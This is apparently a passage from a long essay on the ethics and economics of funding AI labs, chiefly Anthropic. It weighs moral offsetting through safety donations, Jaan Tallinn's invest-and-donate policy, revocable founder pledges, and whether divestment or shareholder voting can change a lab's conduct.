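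Refusing lab money protects an evaluator's independence only if the evaluator can find enough money elsewhere. Governments are the obvious alternative, but TNW reports that Berger told Semafor the American and British AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. An evaluator that turned down money from lab employees, lab investors and foundations connected with either might have to close, leaving the labs with one fewer critic.

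A common fund could let labs pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this idea on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people check some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories also polluted less.

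The same arrangement would suit AI evaluators better than either METR's rule or Apollo's. But the law required the factories to accept an audit, whereas a lab that can refuse access could turn away an evaluator it disliked. There are also too few qualified evaluators for random assignment to make much difference yet.

### The reply that critics have interests too

A conflict of interest doesn't show that a judgement is wrong. Karnofsky's argument about unilateral pauses would be just as good or bad if a stranger had made it, so dismissing it because of his marriage doesn't answer it. People with a stake also often know the most. If Anthropic's shareholders and their relatives had to stay silent, the public would lose some well-informed criticism, including Moskovitz's.

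Poorer critics have financial interests too. Elmore's organisation would benefit from the grants she accuses Coefficient Giving of withholding, and campaigners who raise money by warning about AI would lose income if people stopped worrying. Losing an $80,000 salary may even matter more to a campaigner than losing $80 million would to a billionaire. But the billionaire's bias does more damage, because it can affect dozens of organisations at once.

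Financial ties don't always silence people either. Transformer printed Elmore's accusation although Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and it told its readers so.

A conflict of interest should count for more when others can't check the claim. Anyone can test Karnofsky's reasoning about pauses against the evidence, but outsiders can't test the claim that his seat on OpenAI's board made the company safer. The people who vouch for that claim are Karnofsky, the donor who funded the grant, and a former colleague. Their ties are a good reason to want confirmation from someone independent.

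## Whether safety donations can cancel the harm

Funders with a stake in a lab often say they will give the profits away. If the money makes AI safer, they can argue that it cancels whatever risk their investment added. This is an example of moral offsetting, which means doing good to try to cancel the harm one does or risks.

### Carbon, rivers and murder

The best-known offsets are for carbon emissions. The philosopher John Broome defends them in *Climate Matters* (2012). He thinks each of us has a duty of justice not to harm other people, and that causing greenhouse gas emissions normally violates that duty. But someone who causes a tonne of emissions and pays to remove another tonne leaves the atmosphere as it was, so in his view they harm nobody. Broome accepts that the same money might do more good if spent on medical treatment in a poor country, but such a donation wouldn't satisfy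 the duty of justice, because the emissions would still harm people.

Broome's traveller prevents their own harm, whereas compensation gives people something in return for a harm they still suffer. A factory owner who poisons a river can compensate the fishermen by paying them for their lost catch. An owner who gives the fishermen nothing and builds a library in another country has done some unrelated good.

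Thomas Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* (2019) asks whether good deeds can make up for wrongs other than pollution. There must be some limit. A murderer who donates enough to save two strangers leaves more people alive than if he had done neither, but hardly anyone would say he was allowed to kill. In *Contra Askell on Moral Offsets* (2017), Scott Alexander suggests that people can offset acts that merely make the world worse, such as emitting carbon, but not acts that break the basic rules people rely on each other to keep. Funding a lab is hard to classify because it is a legal and ordinary business decision that, if the critics are right, also puts strangers' lives at risk.

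In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022), Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity consider someone who imposes a risk that would be excessive on its own, and then reduces risk by the same amount. The two acts together seem permissible in some cases but not in others. Suppose a man speeds past a school every morning but pays to repair the brakes of other cars on the road, so that no child is in more danger than before. Most people would still tell him to slow down, since he could pay for the repairs without speeding.

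An investor like Tallinn would say that the comparison omits the fact that his investment pays for the donations, which makes him more like a courier who can afford the repairs only because he earns more by speeding. That is a better defence, but the parents might still ask why the courier gets to decide this for their children.

### Which kind of offset a safety donation is

A catastrophe that threatened everybody would threaten the same people whether it came from Anthropic's systems or a rival's. Research that makes such a catastrophe less likely therefore protects the people the investment endangered, and is similar to Broome's carbon offset. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate. But AI can also do more limited harm. If criminals use an AI system to attack a hospital's computers, research on controlling superhuman AI doesn't help the hospital's patients.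 For them, the donation is an unrelated good, and only a payment to them or the hospital would compensate for the harm.

Timing is also a problem. An investment starts adding risk when the lab speeds up, but the donation may come five or ten years later, too late to help anyone harmed in between.

The people at risk also never agreed to the exchange. Their consent may matter less if the donation leaves each of them no worse off, because they then have less to complain about. But this depends on the donor's estimates of the risk and the remedy, and the people at risk have no say in either. They could also reasonably say they would have preferred the safety research without the extra lab.

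### Tallinn's reasons

Tallinn has justified his investments in several ways over the years. In 2023, he wrote in *I invest in AI. It's the biggest risk to humanity* that he invested to have a voice of concern inside the companies. He had taken part in the discussions that led Google to promise an ethics board for DeepMind when it bought the company, though he says this ultimately failed.

His more recent account puts greater weight on donations. He describes his policy as, roughly, to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and gives three reasons for it:

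- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so refusing to invest would achieve little.
- The richer he is, the more he gives.
- His donations are needed more if AI progresses faster.

The first reason is the replaceability defence, which Tallinn seems to have taken seriously at the time. Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* reports that before investing in Anthropic, he asked Dario Amodei to look for competing offers from venture funds. He wanted to replace another investor rather than add money that would speed up AI.

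However, Tallinn doesn't claim that backing Anthropic was harmless. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that this was also "proliferation", meaning the further spread of a technology he fears.

### Mission hedging

Tallinn's third reason is a case of mission hedging, which means investing in the thing one fears to have more money to fight it if it grows. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran modelled this in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019) for a foundation that fights a harm some company causes, such as pollution. The foundation could sell its shares in the company or ignore its mission when it invests, but Roth Tran showed that it can sometimes do better by holding more of the shares than an ordinary investor would. If the company's profits rise with the harm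 it does, the foundation will have more to spend when its spending is most useful.

For example, suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. A donor can choose between an ordinary fund that will be worth $150 million either way and AI shares that will be worth $250 million if AI advances fast and $50 million if it advances slowly. Both are worth $150 million on average. Suppose also that each $1 million of safety work removes three units of risk if AI advances fast and only one if it advances slowly. The ordinary fund then pays for work that removes 300 units on average, compared with 400 for the AI shares.

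The result depends on how much a dollar can achieve, not on how urgent the problem is. If AI advances too fast for researchers to use the money, each $1 million might remove only half a unit. The ordinary fund then removes 112.5 units on average, compared with only 87.5 for the AI shares. Tallinn needs AI to advance fast enough to make him rich and safety work valuable, but slowly enough that he can sell his shares and researchers can finish their work.

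Share prices also follow expected profits rather than danger. If governments limited AI and the shares fell, Tallinn would have less money when he needed it less, so the hedge would work. But if a serious accident frightened investors, he would lose money just as safety work became more urgent.

Mission hedging is easiest to defend when buying the shares has almost no effect on the company. A foundation that buys a few oil shares on the stock exchange doesn't fund any drilling. Tallinn's money went directly to Anthropic when it was a new company, so he can rely on hedging only if his first reason is also sound.

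### The break-even condition

For a donation to cancel the risk an investment added, this has to be true:

money donated × chance it arrives in time × risk removed per dollar ≥ risk the investment added

CzechCrunch reports a Forbes estimate from November 2026 that Tallinn invested about $60 million in Anthropic and still owns 1.15 percent. At the offering price of $83 a share, his stake was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he paid. These figures are uncertain. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* notes that he hasn't disclosed his exact stake, and Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) says estimates of it differ by billions of euros. The share price also moves quickly. Ámbito estimates that the same holding was worth about $11.1 billion in May and $21 billion when trading opened on 19 November, but five days later the shares briefly traded below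 $83.

Nobody has measured the other quantities in the condition, so the risk figures below are invented. They give the chances in a million of a global catastrophe. The table shows how much risk each $1 billion that arrives in time would have to remove for Tallinn's donations to cancel the harm.

| Risk the investment added | He gives $15.6 billion, with an 80 percent chance it arrives in time | He gives $7.8 billion, with a 50 percent chance | He gives $1.56 billion, with a 25 percent chance |
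|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in a million | 0.8 in a million | 2.6 in a million | 26 in a million |
| 100 in a million | 8 in a million | 26 in a million | 256 in a million |
| 1,000 in a million | 80 in a million | 256 in a million | 2,564 in a million |

Judging whether these levels are achievable requires a guess about how much safety work can reduce the risk. Suppose the total risk from AI is 10 percent, and $10 billion of good work would lower it to 9.9 percent. Each $1 billion then removes 100 in a million, and Tallinn breaks even in six of the nine cases. A 10 percent risk is not especially high by his standards. ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel* quotes him as saying in 2011 that he put his own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe at a two-digit percentage.

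The policy does well in this calculation mainly because the return was so large. A dollar of safety work needs to remove only about 1/208 of the risk that a dollar of investment added under the assumptions in the first column, and about 1/6.5 under those in the last. The return also helps Tallinn answer the objection that he should simply have donated the $60 million in 2021. Early donations may well have done more for a small field, but under the first column's assumptions they would have had to do hundreds of times more per dollar than later ones to beat the policy.

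In 2021 Tallinn couldn't have known that his money would grow 260-fold. If he thought Anthropic had a 5 percent chance of succeeding on that scale and would otherwise fail, his average return would be 13 times his money. Most of the risk from funding Anthropic also came from the possibility that it would succeed. A fair calculation can use averages for both profit and risk or assume success for both, but it can't compare the profit from a leading lab with the small average risk from a start-up that would probably fail.

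### Locked-up shares

Tallinn can't sell his Anthropic shares yet, and Ámbito reports that some holders of more than 0.5 percent must wait up to a year. Suppose he sells as soon as he can and spends the money evenly over the next five years, with a 10 percent chance each year that it becomes too late for safety work to help. On average, about 66 percent of the money would be spent in time. If the yearly chance is 30 percent, that falls to about 27 percent. Tallinn has conceded that his policy "does not work too well" if powerful AI arrives very soon.

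He could give from his other assets in the meantime. By Ámbito's estimates, he had about $1.4 billion outside Anthropic when its shares began trading, though some of it may be just as hard to sell. ERR, citing a list he publishes, puts his donations to AI safety so far at about $170 million. That is a lot for the field, but little of it can have come from Anthropic shares, and he was funding this work long before Anthropic existed. Donations he would have made anyway don't offset the investment, just as trees a traveller already planned to plant don't offset a flight.

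### Too few good projects

Safety organisations may not be able to use so much money well. Tallinn's stake would pay for about 245 grant rounds the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's in 2026. The fund's evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for an applicant, and those estimates normally fall as the grant grows. If every doubling of spending removed the same amount of risk, the last $7.8 billion of Tallinn's stake would remove no more risk than increasing spending from $100 million to $200 million.

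Large donors could help the field grow by paying for computing power, long research programmes or an entire new institute, none of which a $500,000 grant can buy. But finding and training good researchers takes years. As Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, told the AP in an article that KSL published, "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

### Grants that add to the danger

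Safety research can also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to align AI with what people want, and it later helped OpenAI turn its language models into ChatGPT. The research may still have done more good than harm, since a model that follows instructions is also easier to control. But a donor estimating the benefit of funding such work has to subtract the harm from any speed-up in AI development.

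Even well-informed people disagree about whether some projects help at all. Tallinn says that "sign uncertainty sucks", meaning uncertainty about whether a grant does good or harm, and that it comes up repeatedly when the fund's evaluators debate grants. Suppose 60 percent of grants reduce risk and 40 percent increase it by the same amount. The net benefit is then a fifth of what it would be if every grant worked, and the level needed to break even is five times as high.

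One of Tallinn's critics doubted his published priorities, which included certifying data centres, limiting the speed of AI development and building a global off-switch. The critic thought labs could go along with such complicated schemes and later undermine them, and suggested paying for local campaigns against the data centres of the most reckless companies. Tallinn agreed that the list was out of date and passed the criticism on. The local campaigns might be more effective, or they might just move the data centres elsewhere.

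### Pledges that donors can withdraw

Anthropic's founders have made a much larger promise than Tallinn's. All seven have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity, which KSL values at $112 billion at the offering price. But *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's registration statement describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and leaves the timing and recipients open. The founders also wouldn't have to give up control of the company, since a founder who gave away 98 percent of their shares could still help decide how the founders' special share votes.

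Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The shares are worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The fund is a firmer commitment than the founders' pledges because the company has already set the shares aside.

No published figure shows how much of the pledge or the fund will go to AI safety. Amodei defended the pledge mainly as a response to extreme concentration of wealth, and the company says the fund could support nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, including in response to AI's effects on workers. Payments to people who lost their jobs because of AI would compensate victims, which a safety donation can't do, but they wouldn't lower the chance of a catastrophe. Many of the charities hoping for money from Anthropic's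 staff work on global poverty or animal welfare, which may be excellent causes but have little to do with the risks the company creates.

The break-even condition for a pledge must therefore also include the chance that the donor keeps it and the share that goes to safety. If the founders have a 50 percent chance of giving the full $112 billion, and a tenth of it goes to safety, the expected amount for safety is $5.6 billion.

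The founders have already given away some of their money. Lichtenberg reports that 4.6 million of the shares listed under Amodei's name, just under 2 percent of his total, are in donor-advised funds. A donor who puts shares into such a fund no longer owns them but can recommend which charities receive the money, and American law sets no deadline for paying it out. Amodei still votes these shares.

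The historian Benjamin Soskis told the AP that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Even a sincere donor may lose the money before giving it away. Bankman-Fried had promised to give away most of his fortune, but when FTX collapsed, his companies' Anthropic shares went towards repaying its creditors.

Tallinn's record of giving makes his promise more believable than most, but he has no known legal obligation to spend his Anthropic profits on safety. He could remove much of the remaining doubt by irrevocably transferring shares to a charity, with a minimum portion reserved for safety and a deadline for spending it. Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer went to an unnamed nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money will go to safety.

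## Whether refusing or selling shares changes anything

A funder who has lost confidence in a lab can stop funding it, sell its shares, or stay and argue. Divestment means selling shares, or refusing to buy them, because of a moral objection to what the company does. The economist Albert Hirschman called this kind of response "exit" and contrasted it with "voice", which for a shareholder means voting or pressing the company from inside.

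People defend divestment on three grounds. Selling shares might make it more expensive for the company to raise money. It might also mark the company as disreputable, so that employees, customers and legislators turn against it. And some people think it is wrong to profit from harm, even if selling the shares does nothing to reduce it.

### The effect on the cost of capital

A company's cost of capital is the return that investors expect for funding it. If some investors refuse to hold its shares, the price has to fall until others are willing to hold more. The company must then sell a larger stake to raise the same sum, and some of its projects may no longer be worth funding.

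Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate how much the targeted companies' cost of capital rises relative to that of other companies:

rise in cost of capital ≈ market risk premium × V × (γ ÷ (1 − γ)) × (1 − ρ²)

The market risk premium is the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, assumed to be 6 percent. V is the targeted companies' share of the stock market. γ is the fraction of wealth held by investors who refuse to own those companies, so γ ÷ (1 − γ) is how much the remaining investors have to absorb for each dollar of their own. ρ is the correlation between returns on the targeted shares and returns on the rest. When the two groups of shares rise and fall together, investors hardly care which they own, so they will buy what others refuse at a tiny discount.

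The first three rows of the table give the researchers' own results, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The last row uses invented figures for a boycott of AI companies. Its market share is roughly realistic, because seven large technology companies with major AI businesses make up about a fifth of the MSCI World share index, according to Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*

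| Case | V | γ | ρ | Rise in cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies left out of a leading ethical index | 27 percent | 2 percent | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points |
| The same companies, with far more investors refusing | 27 percent | 33 percent | 0.93 | 10.6 basis points |
| Companies that no socially conscious fund holds | 18 percent | 2 percent | 0.80 | 0.79 basis points |
| AI companies (invented) | 20 percent | 10 percent | 0.80 | 4.8 basis points |

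If a company's cost of capital is 10 percent, a project that earns $100 million a year forever is worth $1 billion. Raising that cost by 0.44 basis points lowers the project's value by about $440,000, and raising it by 10.6 basis points lowers the value by about $10.5 million. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* reports that an earlier version of the calculation had a high estimate of 8 basis points, which the researchers considered too small to affect what companies invest in.

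The study also found that share prices rose by an average of 0.24 percent when companies joined the ethical index between 2002 and 2021, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero.

AI shares could be somewhat more sensitive. The short formula assumes that the targeted shares are about as volatile as the market. If AI shares were twice as volatile, the full formula would give four times the effect, or about 19 basis points in the last row. The $1 billion project would then lose about 2 percent of its value, which would still do little to slow a company that expects its revenue to multiply.

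The model describes large companies whose shares trade freely. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) cites a review of the evidence, which found that divestment has little or no lasting effect on the prices of listed shares but can raise the cost of capital for other kinds of investment. So if refusing to fund Anthropic ever made a difference, it was probably when the company was private and had few potential backers.

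Loans may also be a better target than shares. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013), a University of Oxford study, suggests that campaigners would find it easier to cut off debt than equity, because lending depends more on a few large banks. Anthropic depends on borrowing by its suppliers. One of them, the data centre company Nscale, had a $44.6 billion contract with Anthropic in November 2026 but still lacked binding financing for it, according to a column in The Business Times. Banks that refused to lend to Nscale might delay the data centre capacity Anthropic is relying on, unless another company guaranteed the debt, as Nvidia has reportedly considered doing.

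### Who received the money from Anthropic's listing

On 18 November Anthropic (2026) set the price of its shares at $83 and offered 980 million of them. The banks managing the sale could buy another 147 million from the company at the same price, and they bought them all. Anthropic sold about 98 percent of the resulting 1.127 billion shares, and existing holders sold the rest. Someone who paid $8,300 for 100 shares in the offering therefore gave about $8,126 to the company and $174 to the selling holders, before fees.

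People who bought shares on the exchange the next day paid other shareholders, so they could help Anthropic only by supporting the share price. That price affects how much the company can raise in future and how much its employees' shares are worth, but one small buyer has almost no effect on it.

Even in the offering, one investor's refusal would have changed little. The Business Times column cites a Bloomberg report of 12 November that orders were about six times the number of shares on offer. Investors who expected large allocations were already reselling part of them at a premium of 3 to 5 percent. Swedbank's pension funds in Estonia received about €6.26 million of shares, according to Äripäev's *Swedbanki pensionifondid said Anthropicu aktsiaid 6,26 miljoni euro eest* (2026). That was less than 0.01 percent of the offering. If Swedbank had refused, the banks running the offering could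 easily have given the shares to another investor whose order they had cut.

### What a coordinated refusal would have needed

If all the orders reflected real demand, investors who placed more than five sixths of them would have had to refuse before any of the original 980 million shares went unsold. The true threshold was probably lower, because investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. If real demand was twice the number of shares offered, some would have gone unsold if investors accounting for more than half of that demand had refused.

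A smaller boycott could still have cost Anthropic money. At a price 10 percent lower, the company would have raised about $9.2 billion less. If demand had been weak, the banks might not have made their additional purchase, which brought in $12.2 billion.

A boycott would also have had to cut off Anthropic's other sources of money. The $26 billion private sale to technology companies, in which Google and Nvidia each took $10 billion, was separate from the public orders. Anthropic also had enough cash and credit to cover about two years of its commitments at the first year's rate, so a failed offering would have limited its later plans without stopping it immediately. The investors would therefore have had to refuse to fund the next private round too, and persuade lenders to withhold credit.

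Keeping such an agreement might have been the hardest part. If a boycott lowers the share price, its members have more to gain by leaving it and buying shares. Broccardo and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily check whether an individual has kept a promise to sell, whereas Norway's sovereign wealth fund regularly publishes its holdings. A boycott of Anthropic would have needed members like that fund, which had large sums to withhold and holdings that others could check.

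### Marking the company as disreputable

Ansar and colleagues also expected fossil fuel divestment to have little direct effect on share prices. Over three decades, only about 80 of the more than 1,000 organisations and funds that might have sold their tobacco shares sold a substantial amount. The researchers thought stigma was the greater threat to fossil fuel companies, because it can drive away employees, suppliers and customers and make politicians reluctant to help.

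They described divestment campaigns as spreading in three waves. Religious groups and public health organisations sell first, then universities and cities, and finally large funds around the world. The early sales are small but attract publicity. Harvard announced in 1990 that it had sold nearly $58 million of tobacco shares, a trivial sum for the industry, and said it was concerned about marketing to teenagers.

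The researchers found that in almost every campaign they reviewed, campaigners successfully lobbied for laws restricting the companies. This is the strongest evidence for divestment as a political tactic, but it's hard to know how much selling shares contributed. Campaigns usually grow when the public is already turning against an industry, and the same public may elect legislators who would have acted anyway. WWF-UK, an environmental charity with an interest in the subject, helped pay for the study.

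The evidence that stigma lowers a company's value is weaker. The researchers compared the Russian oil company Rosneft with ExxonMobil in 2013. Rosneft produced slightly more oil but was worth $88 billion to Exxon's $407 billion. They attributed the difference to the stigma of Rosneft's poor governance. But investors could reasonably fear that the Russian state, which controlled Rosneft, would take their profits, and that fear has little to do with moral disapproval.

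Stigma might affect AI labs most through recruitment. Broccardo and colleagues argue that a boycott by workers is more likely to succeed than one by consumers when the workers are highly qualified and hard to replace. Frontier labs compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care what their colleagues think of their employer. Some of these researchers might reconsider a job offer if a well-known early investor sold its shares and publicly explained why, but not if it sold them quietly.

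According to a University of Cambridge report, opponents of divestment consider it "a hollow gesture" and think the moral course is to do something more likely to bring about change. This criticism is fair when the seller has no further plan. But in a campaign for a particular law, a sale can draw attention to the demand and show that the seller was willing to give something up for it.

But the campaign might harm the wrong company. The Oxford researchers expected stigma to fall hardest on companies that seem to say one thing and do another. Anthropic talks about danger more than most of its competitors, so it is especially open to that charge. If researchers left Anthropic for a less careful lab that had promised less, the campaign could make the race more dangerous. A campaigner who wants every lab to slow down can reduce this risk by applying the same standard to OpenAI, Google and Meta.

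### Refusing to profit

In 1758 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting of the Quakers told its members to stop holding slaves. Broccardo and colleagues treat this as an early case of responsible investing, and note that the Quakers acted on principle without calculating the effect. Adam Smith suspected that the Quakers would not have freed their slaves if they had owned many. Later historians replied that the Philadelphia Quakers had made a substantial financial sacrifice.

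Someone who thinks that building superhuman AI is wrong in itself may think the same of owning Anthropic's shares. Many critics of the labs instead want them to go more slowly or accept stricter rules, just as most investors concerned about the climate want companies to emit less carbon rather than disappear. For these critics, owning the shares is objectionable only if it contributes to the race or lets the owner benefit improperly from it.

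When the Quakers freed their slaves, they ended the wrong done to those people. A Quaker who sold his slaves to a neighbour would no longer have been a slaveholder, but they would still have been enslaved. Selling shares is closer to selling slaves than to freeing them, because the company carries on with another owner. A shareholder can do nothing with the shares that corresponds to setting someone free, since even cancelling them would only give the other shareholders a larger portion of the company.

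Selling doesn't avoid the profit either, since an early investor who bought shares for less than $1 and sells them at $83 still collects the gain that is wrong under the principle. The argument is therefore a better reason never to buy, or to give up the gain, than to sell and keep the money. People who rely on it also shouldn't claim that selling makes anyone safer, because that doesn't follow from the argument.

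### Exit against voice

Broccardo and colleagues compare selling shares with voting in a mathematical model. Each company can operate in a harmful way or pay to switch to a clean one. Some shareholders care only about their own wealth, while others also care somewhat about what happens to strangers.

For example, suppose a company has a million equal shareholders. Switching would cost it $100 million and prevent $300 million of harm to outsiders. Each shareholder would lose $100, and the world would gain a net $200 million. A shareholder who values a stranger's dollar at only a millionth of their own would value this gain at $200 and vote to switch. Voting can therefore produce the best result even when most shareholders are only slightly altruistic.

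Selling works much less well than voting in the model, because selfish investors buy the shares and offset most of the effect on the price. Unless the most altruistic investors are willing to bear most of the cost of the change themselves, nobody sells and no company changes. Selling can also do harm, by pushing companies into changes that cost more than they achieve. But if most shareholders are entirely selfish, a vote fails and selling, though still weak, is the better option.

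The model assumes that everyone knows how much harm a company does, but equally altruistic shareholders disagree about whether slower AI development would save lives or lead to more deaths. It also treats the harm from each company separately, but if shareholders of one lab voted to slow it down, a rival might take the lead.

Shareholders who own shares in many companies could deal with the second problem better than any single lab can. A pension fund that holds Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could vote for the same limit at all four, so that none lost ground to the others by accepting it. In the model, the case for voting holds even when shareholders vote on all their companies at once. But some founders control their companies' votes, and OpenAI has no public shareholders.

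Broccardo and colleagues foresaw that founders might block voice by giving themselves special voting rights. They also admit that their model leaves out publicity, the main advantage of exit. The press may report a shareholder vote twice, when the company announces it and when the votes are counted, but can report an exit campaign each time somebody famous joins. The economist Oliver Hart, one of Broccardo's co-authors, has since signed the public statement calling Anthropic unsafe, a form of pressure that requires no shares.

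### What investors have asked of AI companies

Shareholder proposals on AI have drawn substantial support at some technology companies. In February 2024, a trade union federation's proposal that Apple report on its use of AI received about 37.5 percent of the vote. A similar proposal at Netflix received about 43 percent that June. Both failed. They asked for disclosure rather than slower AI development, and neither company is a frontier lab.

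All 10 shareholder proposals at Meta failed in May 2026. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14 percent of the company but casts about 61 percent of the votes, so no proposal can pass without his support. This also makes the totals misleading, because a proposal that received only 20 percent of the vote could have had a slight majority of the votes cast by everyone else.

In October 2026 a coalition of investors with more than $11 trillion in assets published a joint statement of what they expect from companies on AI. According to Caldecott, they want companies to publish their principles and policies, have their boards oversee AI, show that they follow their policies, and assess the effects of what they do. The requests are sensible, but a lab could meet them all and still train its next model as fast as possible. Caldecott notes that the statement takes no position on the questions that divide investors.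 At a large investor conference that month, he heard many calls for AI policies but very little about what the policies should contain.

Caldecott, who also worked on the 2013 fossil fuel study, is trying to fill this gap with Silicon Boundaries, a joint project with Theia Finance Labs. It defines a "safe operating space" for AI, whose limits are the points where AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. In October it published fifteen questions for investors, including whether progress at the frontier should slow down and whether developers should submit to independent audits. Each question has two possible answers, and the project groups the common combinations into seven types of investor. For example, a "safety first" investor worries most about catastrophe and loss of control, and a "growth first" investor about losing the benefits by moving too slowly.

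The questions can help a fund decide what it would vote for, or which companies it would refuse to own, before it has a stake to defend, but they don't show which answers are right. In the project's draft assessment, Anthropic directly touches at least 20 of the project's 45 boundaries. This count measures how widely the company affects society, not how much harm it does.

New York City's pension funds show how hard it is for a large investor to avoid buying an AI company's shares. Mark Levine, the city comptroller, who oversees the funds, wrote to Dario Amodei to ask Anthropic to postpone its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety and security, but Anthropic went ahead. The funds had $330 billion in assets and only about $7 million of exposure to Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. But they track the Russell 3000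 index, so they would automatically buy Anthropic's shares once the company joined it.

Levine has generally preferred to keep shares and press the companies. *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026) reports that he called on the software company Palantir to hold an independent human rights inquiry. His office has also called for a strong safety framework for the most powerful AI systems. It acknowledges in *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* that the pension funds invest in every level of the AI industry. A fund that declined to invest in Anthropic but kept an ordinary index fund would still own part of Anthropic through Amazon and Google.

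One institution's refusal to invest in SpaceX comes close to the exclusion of an AI lab. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models as well as rockets, went public in June 2026 under rules that gave Elon Musk very strong control. Bloomberg (2026) names AkademikerPension, a Danish pension fund with $25 billion in assets, among investors for whom the company's governance was a dealbreaker. Levine and the heads of two other public pension funds instead wrote to SpaceX with their objections, on behalf of investors with more than $1 trillion in combined assets (NYC Comptroller, 2026). Levine said they received no answer, and the $75 billion offering still had more orders than shares. These objections concerned shareholders' rights rather than the dangers of AI, but a campaign against a lab over safety would face the same obstacle.

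### What a minority vote can do at Anthropic

Other shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can show how much opposition there is. If a proposal to require outside approval of new training runs received 30 percent of all votes, about 60 percent of the votes outside the founders' special share would have supported it. The founders could ignore the result, but they would find it harder to claim that investors were forcing them to hurry.

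Shareholders may also have some legal leverage, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh its stated public purpose against profit. Delaware law allows holders of at least $2 million of such a company's listed shares (about 24,100 shares at $83 each) to sue if the directors fail to do this. Courts give directors wide discretion in how they balance the two, so a lawsuit would be more useful against a board that ignored the public purpose than against one that weighed it badly.

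Private persuasion may achieve more than either. Broccardo and colleagues cite several studies in which socially responsible funds changed companies' behaviour through private discussions. But most of those companies had to worry about losing a shareholder vote. Anthropic's founders don't, so an investor has to offer them something else, such as a good argument or a commitment to buy shares in the next offering if the company meets certain conditions.

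### The choices of a worried early holder

An early investor like Jaan Tallinn bought his shares from Anthropic years ago, and selling them now wouldn't take any money back from the company. The usual objection to selling is that a less scrupulous owner will get the votes. Berk and van Binsbergen make this point about divestment in general, and Ansar and colleagues warn that the new owners may put less pressure on companies. The objection is weak at Anthropic because ordinary shareholders' votes count for little while the founders keep control. A sale would also remove the holder's financial reason to be lenient with the company.

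Keeping the shares makes sense if the holder uses them to press for something specific. An investor could ask Anthropic to delay a particular training run until outside evaluators had approved it, and set a deadline for an answer. Without a demand or a deadline, the holder can end up keeping the shares and only occasionally expressing concern. The other serious reason to keep them is to fund larger donations later, which depends on the holder's plans for giving rather than on any influence over Anthropic.

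A charity that receives shares in a lab also takes on a financial interest in the lab's success, unless it sells them. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund has such an interest because the company's board may give it another 2 percent of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by half above a starting level, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund can't spend its shares on lobbying or political campaigns, so a donor who wants to pay for a campaign to slow the labs down would do better to sell the shares and give cash to an organisation that is free to run one.

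An investor can also sell most of their shares and still speak as a shareholder. Someone with $15 billion of Anthropic shares could sell nearly all of them when the restrictions on sales end, publish the reasons, and keep $2 million worth. That would be enough to attend meetings, vote and perhaps sue, with little to lose if the price fell. The holder might lose private access to the founders, who could resent a public sale. How much that matters depends on what the access has achieved, so before deciding, the holder should try to name a decision that Anthropic changed because of it.
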